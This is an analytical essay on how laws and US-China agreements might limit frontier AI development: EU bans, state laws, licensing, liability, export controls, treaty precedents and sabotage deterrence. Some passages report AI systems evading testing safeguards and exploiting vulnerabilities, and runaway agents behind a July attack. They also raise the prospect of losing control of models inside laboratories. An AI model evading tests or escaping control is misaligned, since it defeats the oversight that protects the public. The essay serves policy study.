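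A company's proposals are better judged by their details than by the company's motives. In November Amodei proposed a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. He wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws, and AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they had obeyed the federal one. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Amodei's company, strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A firm trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for a single national rule that protected it from lawsuits. But Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", so his law would leave out what most of the campaigners want.

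### The European bans

The closest thing to red lines in force is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. The original list bans eight practices:

1. Manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm.
2. Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm.
3. Scoring people's social behaviour and treating them worse in unrelated settings.
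4. Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone.
5. Scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases.
6. Reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.
7. Sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation.
8. Live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person.

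National authorities enforce the bans. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion. But a company also considers its chance of being caught. If that chance is one in four, the expected fine is €350 million, which will not deter a violation worth more than that to the company.

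Nobody announced a fine under Article 5 in its first year, so older cases are a better guide to how the bans may work. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million under privacy law for collecting billions of faces from the internet, a practice Article 5 now forbids. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the authority had no power over it. Governments can be equally hard to restrain. In spring 2025 Hungary let its police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including Budapest's Pride march. Rights groups argued that this broke the new ban, but the fines did not apply until August, and a Hungarian authority would have been responsible for imposing them.

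The eight bans in Article 5 are all use limits. They forbid selling, deploying or using AI for the listed purposes. The Act exempts systems built only for military or national security purposes, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. A company could therefore train a superintelligence in the EU and keep it in the laboratory without breaking any of the bans. The Act's separate rules for large general-purpose models address the danger more directly, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or recall such a model. But those rules require developers to manage the risk and do not limit how capable a model may be.

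### California and New York

California's frontier law took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety information, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and its fines rise to $3 million for a repeated violation.

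The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, came much closer to a red line, because it would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law relies on disclosure instead. A company can now take a risk and still comply with the law, as long as it first publishes a careful description of that risk. The fines also matter less than the publicity, since $3 million is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

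### Five ways to enforce a development limit

None of these laws would stop a training run. A state that wanted to stop one could choose among several tools, which take effect at different times and require a regulator to have different information.

| Tool | When it acts | What the regulator must know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing before training | Before the model exists | The planned compute and methods, and what they are likely to produce | The forecast is wrong, or the developer improves an approved model later |
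| Approval before release | After training, before sale | What the finished model can do and how well its safeguards work | The developer uses the model internally without releasing it |
| Liability | After harm | Who caused the harm and whether they took reasonable care | The harm exceeds what the company can pay |
| Criminal penalties | After a violation, though fear of them acts earlier | What a particular person did and knew | The definition is vague, or responsibility is spread over a large team |
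| Market exclusion | When a company tries to sell | Whether the company has complied | The developer sells elsewhere, or the government depends on its products |

Licensing is the only one of the five that reliably acts before a dangerous model exists, so anyone who fears losing control of a model inside the laboratory has to start there. It also requires the most foresight, because the regulator has to judge a model that nobody has built. The regulator will probably rely on planned training compute, which has all the weaknesses of a compute cap. A refusal is hard to defend in public, because the applicant can always say that the model would have been harmless.

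Requiring approval before release gives the regulator a real model to test. Governments regulate medicines this way, and it works because an untested drug does no harm in a warehouse. An unreleased AI agent can do harm from inside the laboratory, so the regulator would have to approve it before internal use. By then the developer has already spent the money to build it and has a strong incentive to argue for approval.

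Liability requires no forecasts or inspectors, and it makes companies pay attention to risks that regulators have never thought of. But its deterrent effect is limited because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion risked an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion, a $10 billion precaution that lowered the chance of the accident by one percentage point would save the world an expected $100 billion. It would save the company only $5 billion, so a company that cared only about money would not pay for it. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, but no insurer could cover one this large, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a claim.

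Criminal penalties avoid that limit, since executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. The 20-year terms in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would frighten most people. But a prosecutor has to prove what an individual knew, and hundreds of people build a frontier model, each responsible for a small part. The threat of prison also encourages employees to write less down, which makes inspections harder.

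Market exclusion works well against companies that depend on a large market, and the federal government is a large customer. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules includes a procurement gate, which would keep companies that failed certain requirements from selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the blueprint's list of duties is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For instance, a procurement gate that depends on audits cannot work until somebody has set standards for the audits.

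The United States seems to have used market exclusion once already. According to Parekh, the government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. If so, the government can act within weeks. But excluding a model from the market does not stop its developer from using it to build the next one.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* prefers a different arrangement, in which outside assessors would estimate how much danger each company was creating and the government would cap it. The group admits that this needs more preparation and would be difficult to do competently. Assessors would have to tell, for example, which of a company's conversations with its AI were automating research. The paper's example of a cap is an existential risk below 1% a month. One company at that limit would create an 11% risk of catastrophe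 over a year, and five such companies, if their risks were independent, would create a risk of about 45%. Few voters would accept that if they knew the figures. A regulator would have to set the cap far lower, at a level where no assessor can distinguish a safe company from a dangerous one.

A state would combine several tools, as it does for nuclear power, where operators need a licence, face inspections and pay for accidents up to a cap. For a limit on AI development, the most useful combination is probably licensing and criminal penalties for training without a licence. A prosecutor would then only have to prove that a company ran a large training job without a licence, which data centre records can show, and not that the resulting system was superintelligent.

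### The obstacle in Washington

Any of these tools would need a law or a willing president to work across the United States, and Trump alternated between mockery and mild interest that autumn. He called the fear of AI a hoax in September, then gathered the companies at the White House on 29 September to sign the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

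In early October Trump announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence. A month later, Reuters reported him saying that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He seems to accept that AI is dangerous but to reject standing rules that would limit what he or the companies can do about it. His administration might still order a particular model off the market, but without a published threshold no developer could know in advance what would trigger such an order.

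Trump and his allies have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's stayed in force.

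The usual argument for overriding state laws is that fifty sets of rules would burden companies and slow the country down. This argument has some force for rules such as those on labelling AI-generated images, where a company might have to redesign its product for each state. It is weak for frontier safety, because the two main laws are very similar and cover only a handful of companies. If Congress overrode those two laws without passing a federal one, the main domestic constraints on the largest American developers would be their own frameworks, court cases after an accident, and presidential decisions that could change from week to week.

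## Agreement between rival states

The most common objection to a red line is that a country that stops alone lets a rival take the lead. If Congress strictly limited AI development, Chinese developers could carry on even if every American company obeyed. Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The objection's strength depends on how far ahead the United States is, how fast a slowdown would use up its lead, and whether China would accept a limit too.

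### How much slowing the lead allows

Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he estimates that American laboratories are six months to a year ahead of China's, a lead he considers clear but not dominant. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle the industry's growth, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). But a country with a large lead can slow down more without losing it than a country with a small lead can.

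The table shows how long the lead would last if China kept up a steady pace.

| American pace, compared with China's | Time until a six-month lead is gone | Time until a twelve-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Four-fifths | 30 months | 60 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but produces no more delay in total. By the time China catches up, American companies have given up exactly as many months of progress as they were ahead. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but the lead could provide at most one year, and only if the companies gave up all of it.

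They may be able to slow down more than this if AI-assisted research has made them faster than their Chinese rivals. A company that advances twice as fast as its competitor can halve its speed without its lead shrinking. Amodei seems to mean something like this when he says that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" means losing little strategic advantage.

China's pace also depends partly on America's. In July, Anthropic said that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation of American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If much of China's progress comes from copying, it will slow when there is less to copy, and the American lead will last longer than the table suggests.

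How much a lead in AI would matter is also unclear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, nobody should assume the United States would still control it.

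That last question matters most for a ban on superintelligence. If the first country to build superintelligence would lose control of it, being first is no advantage. The usual objection to stopping alone is then much weaker, although the rival could still build it.

### What China has said about limits

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and in July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation with headquarters in Shanghai. Neither set a ceiling on what Chinese companies could build. In September 2026 Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN*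 (2026).

Some Chinese scientists support red lines, including Andrew Yao, who took part in the Beijing meeting on them. Scientists cannot commit their government, but their support makes it harder to argue that nobody in China shares Western fears of AI.

McGuire thinks the United States and China are exceedingly unlikely to reach an agreement to govern AI development for now. He argues that both governments want to reduce the risks of AI but put leadership first, and that China still believes it can overtake the United States. He finds no case in which a trailing state agreed to limit a strategically critical technology before concluding that it had lost the race.

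McGuire's evidence comes from the treaties between Washington and Moscow. Most of them kept the two arsenals roughly equal, as they already were. SALT II, START and New START, for instance, set identical caps on the missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. The clearest exception is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. By then, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that his country could not afford to continue the arms race. McGuire therefore wants the United States to convince China that it cannot catch up, so that China will prefer an early deal.

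The history is a good reason not to expect China to sign an agreement out of goodwill. But it covers only a few treaties, all about weapons that posed no risk of escaping their owners' control. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would have a reason to accept limits even while it was behind. McGuire's strategy also takes time, and Chinese leaders could respond to it by racing harder.

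### Amodei's levels of agreement

In September, ABC News reported that Amodei had described three kinds of agreement that the United States might reach with its adversaries, from the easiest to the hardest. He did not expect any of them to be simple, and he stressed in his essay that compliance would be difficult to verify. Under a more restrictive agreement, each government would have to show the other more.

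| Agreement | What each side would have to reveal | Why a government might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses | Its laws, and how well its companies' safeguards work | It might have to restrict open models |
| Testing before release | Access to finished models, or trustworthy test results | The results could expose military abilities |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Unreleased models, research records and use of compute | Inspectors could learn how the best models are made |

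#### Banning dangerous uses

Amodei's example of the easiest agreement is a ban on using AI to produce biological weapons, or allowing users to do so. The United States and China already belong to a treaty that forbids making such weapons by any method. The new agreement would add a duty on companies to stop their customers from making them with AI. Each government could test from outside whether the other country's public models answer dangerous questions, so neither would have to reveal much.

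Open models complicate even the easiest agreement on Amodei's list. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so a serious ban would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model or prevent the model's release. China promotes open models as an alternative to American models, so the agreement could require more of China than of the United States.

#### Testing before release

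Governments could run the same tests separately and exchange results, or let a global standards body test every model. China already has part of a testing system. Since 2023 it has required companies to complete security assessments for many chatbots before offering them to the public. Those assessments deal largely with political content, whereas Amodei wants tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

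Cyberattack tests are awkward for rival governments to share. A government that sees a high score learns what its rival could do to its computers, and if the model finds a previously unknown flaw, the testers learn about that too. Governments could share only whether a model passed or failed, but then each would have to trust the other's examiners.

A sealed facility might work better, where the developer runs the model and foreign testers supply the questions but cannot copy the model. This would still miss any model that a company used only inside its laboratory.

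#### A speed limit on self-improvement

Anthropic has applied a small version of the hardest agreement to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a law, and that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop rather than just slow down.

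Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off. Waiting 14 days after each would add 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is at least as long as the American lead. The true delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Even so, the longer wait, which is the one that might do some good, would also be the riskier one for the United States to adopt alone.

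To enforce a waiting period in both countries, inspectors would have to know when each laboratory finished training a model and which models its research agents were using. They would also need to see records of work on undisclosed systems. The methods for checking chips could show that a large training run took place, but not which model designed the next experiment. Companies would be showing a foreign government their most valuable secrets, and governments would be letting a rival inspect a possible source of military power.

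Amodei compares the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side able to deter the other. Unlike those treaties, which capped a quantity, a speed limit caps a rate. If the United States is a year ahead and both countries obey the same speed limit, it will still be a year ahead in a decade. By agreeing, China would give up its chance to catch up, which McGuire expects a trailing state to refuse to do.

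A red line on capability has the opposite effect, because the leading country reaches it first and has to wait there while the other eventually catches up. Washington would dislike losing its lead, but the result would be the parity that most of the nuclear treaties relied on. The two countries therefore have selfish reasons to prefer different limits, and a deal might have to combine them, for example with a speed limit now and a fixed ceiling on capability later.

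### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

The UN moved AI up its agenda after the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Aguirre, its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned on 21 September that current safeguards were "unravelling". Member states had agreed to create the panel a year earlier, and it can advise governments but cannot set rules for them.

On the same day, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under human control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities". The signatories called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

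Counts of the supporters vary. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries, since some countries had more than one signatory. Aguirre wrote of a declaration by 22 countries, and Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission a day later. The first supporters included Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands. They can regulate AI sold in their markets, but none has a leading frontier developer, so their signatures alone would not stop a dangerous training run.

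The next day, Trump rejected any global attempt to regulate AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell speech.

On 23 September France brought Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, before the Security Council. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman asked for fast, accurate reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them. Altman and Amodei said they would slow down if they saw a threat, but ABC News noted that their companies had both released new models since calling for slower development the week before.

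The Security Council's decisions can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put control of AI at the centre of the G20 when Britain leads it in 2027, and to seek a single set of global standards. The G20 includes both countries, though its decisions are not binding.

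#### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. The White House told Berkowitz (2026) that a new Super Intelligence Dialogue would meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a meeting.

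An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it would not limit AI development. If runaway American agents attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack, and a quick message from Washington could help correct that. But a government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI took about nine days to connect the July attack to its own agents, and a country under attack might not wait that long to respond.

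In November, governments and companies backed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published a version as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which declares that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety complained that the text was too weak.

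Xi again proposed cooperation on AI before he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). They agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance is a minor financial site, so its report should be treated as unconfirmed. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

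The autumn therefore produced a way to talk about accidents and a promise of further talks, but not the kind of limit on development that the Global Call wanted by the end of the year. Disputes over definitions could delay the next stage for a long time. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes governments arguing in 2025 over whether talks on autonomous weapons should cover only "lethal" ones. Most wanted to drop the word, but China and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it, so the two rivals agreed on keeping the scope of a possible treaty narrow.

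### The treaties that campaigners cite

#### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty, which every UN member has joined, is the most encouraging precedent. It succeeded partly because the chemicals it limited were replaceable. DuPont, the largest producer, had less reason to fight the coming limits because it made only a small part of its money from those chemicals and expected to sell the substitutes.

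The treaty also barred members from trading the chemicals with countries that had not joined, so a country that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. Poorer members got extra time to phase out the chemicals, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for it. Cheating could be detected by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within about two years.

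Similarly few companies make advanced AI chips, so members of an AI treaty could refuse to supply countries outside it. But a secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere. Superintelligence also has no full substitute, since narrow AI tools would not provide the military advantage that governments fear losing. The technology that the leading AI companies would have to limit is most or all of their business.

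#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. In return, the other members get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these members do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

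In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, along with American and Soviet promises to protect their allies. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq hid a weapons programme while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were visiting its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

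AI chips, like uranium, are scarce, physical and countable. A treaty could require countries to declare them and admit inspectors, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would. But better algorithms let the same chips train better models over time, whereas stored uranium does not become more powerful. A stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb, can also be copied in minutes.

Campaigners less often mention that Washington and Moscow worked together on the treaty because both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. The treaty's terms were unequal, and neither had to give up its own weapons or submit to the same inspections as other countries. The United States and China might find it equally easy to restrict AI in other countries, though those countries could complain of hegemony, as Fu Cong has. Such restrictions would not limit the United States and China, the two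 countries most likely to build superintelligence first.

#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, so it most resembles a red line. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, partly because his advisers thought the weapons had little military value. The treaty included no inspections.

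The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that held its official text. It then expanded its secret biological weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but learned the full scale of the programme only after scientists began to defect in 1989. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would not catch violators and would endanger commercial and defence secrets.

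AI resembles biology more than nuclear physics in some important ways. The same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, just as the same data centre can train a medical model or a forbidden one. Companies in both fields have secrets they want to keep from inspectors. Frontier training needs far more specialised equipment than a biological weapons laboratory, so inspectors would have a better chance of finding it. But the Soviet case shows that a superpower can sign a total ban, break it on an enormous scale and keep other countries from proving it for more than a decade. If an AI treaty failed in the same way, the side that complied might have much less time to find out.

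### When a state refuses

#### Chip controls

The United States already restricts the advanced chips that China can buy. In November 2026 it closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres, and it required licences for five countries where the risk of diversion was high. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains that supporters of pacing want such controls because, if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify a speed limit, the United States can reasonably slow down only if China does too.

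The research group estimated how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies by 2030. The estimate depends on American policy and on whether China learns to make enough chips of its own.

| American policy | China's chip production stays weak | China's chip production grows strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese companies renting American compute | 5 times as much | 3 times as much |
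| Strict enforcement | 17 times as much | 5 times as much |

Strict export controls make the largest difference if China's chip industry struggles. If it succeeds, strict controls leave the United States with a fivefold advantage, no larger than it would have under looser controls if China's industry struggled. Jensen Huang argued as head of Nvidia that tighter controls would only push China to become self-sufficient. Chen and Tozzi (2026) say in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must also persuade its partners to keep chipmaking machines from China, because American companies do not make all of them.

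Chip controls can weaken a rival, but they are a poor way to enforce an agreement unless the rival can get them lifted by complying. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping export controls in place. China would then get no more chips by accepting a limit than by refusing one. McGuire would answer that a weaker China has more reason to settle. That may be true, but a government that expects the controls to remain whatever it does also has a strong reason to build its own chips and keep racing.

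#### Trade exclusion

Members of an agreement could also refuse to trade with countries outside it, as the Montreal Protocol's members did. This could work against a small country that wanted to host a laboratory the agreement banned. Against China or the United States it would be very expensive, because both can retaliate. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that factories need for magnets and electronics, and the two governments later negotiated a truce.

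Shutting only unsafe AI companies out of the market, as Aguirre wants, would cost less. But customs controls cannot stop people from downloading an open model, and the ban would have little effect on a military programme that sells nothing.

#### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed a form of enforcement that needs no treaty. They argue that any major power would stop a rival from gaining total dominance through AI if it could. A state that saw a rival making a dangerous bid for superintelligence could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as damaging a training run from inside. If that failed, it could attack the data centres with computer viruses and, as a last resort, with missiles. Since each side knows that the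 other can do this, neither should make such a bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The idea has advantages over a treaty. States don't have to trust each other or sign anything, and data centres are large, fragile and hard to move. Its three proponents also suggest ways to reduce the danger, including building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance how each side would escalate.

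Critics object that sabotage could start a war. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a visible attack, but sabotage means striking first, at a research project whose progress outsiders can only guess. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is about to build superintelligence in secret. Suppose also that intelligence services would detect nine out of ten such projects, but would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. If every alarm led to a strike, about five in six strikes would hit a project that was not close to superintelligence, in a country that probably had nuclear weapons.

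The threat of sabotage also gives each side reasons to act dangerously. A government that expects sabotage will hide its laboratories, spread its chips among many sites and tell its rival less. The rival will then be tempted to strike before the project is too well protected. If AI research speeds up, leaders might have only weeks to decide.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that the threat exists whether or not anyone writes it down, and that clear rules would make it safer. But the threat can deter only if each government knows which projects would provoke an attack. The two governments would therefore have to settle what level of AI development is forbidden and how to recognise it, which are also the hardest questions in writing a treaty.
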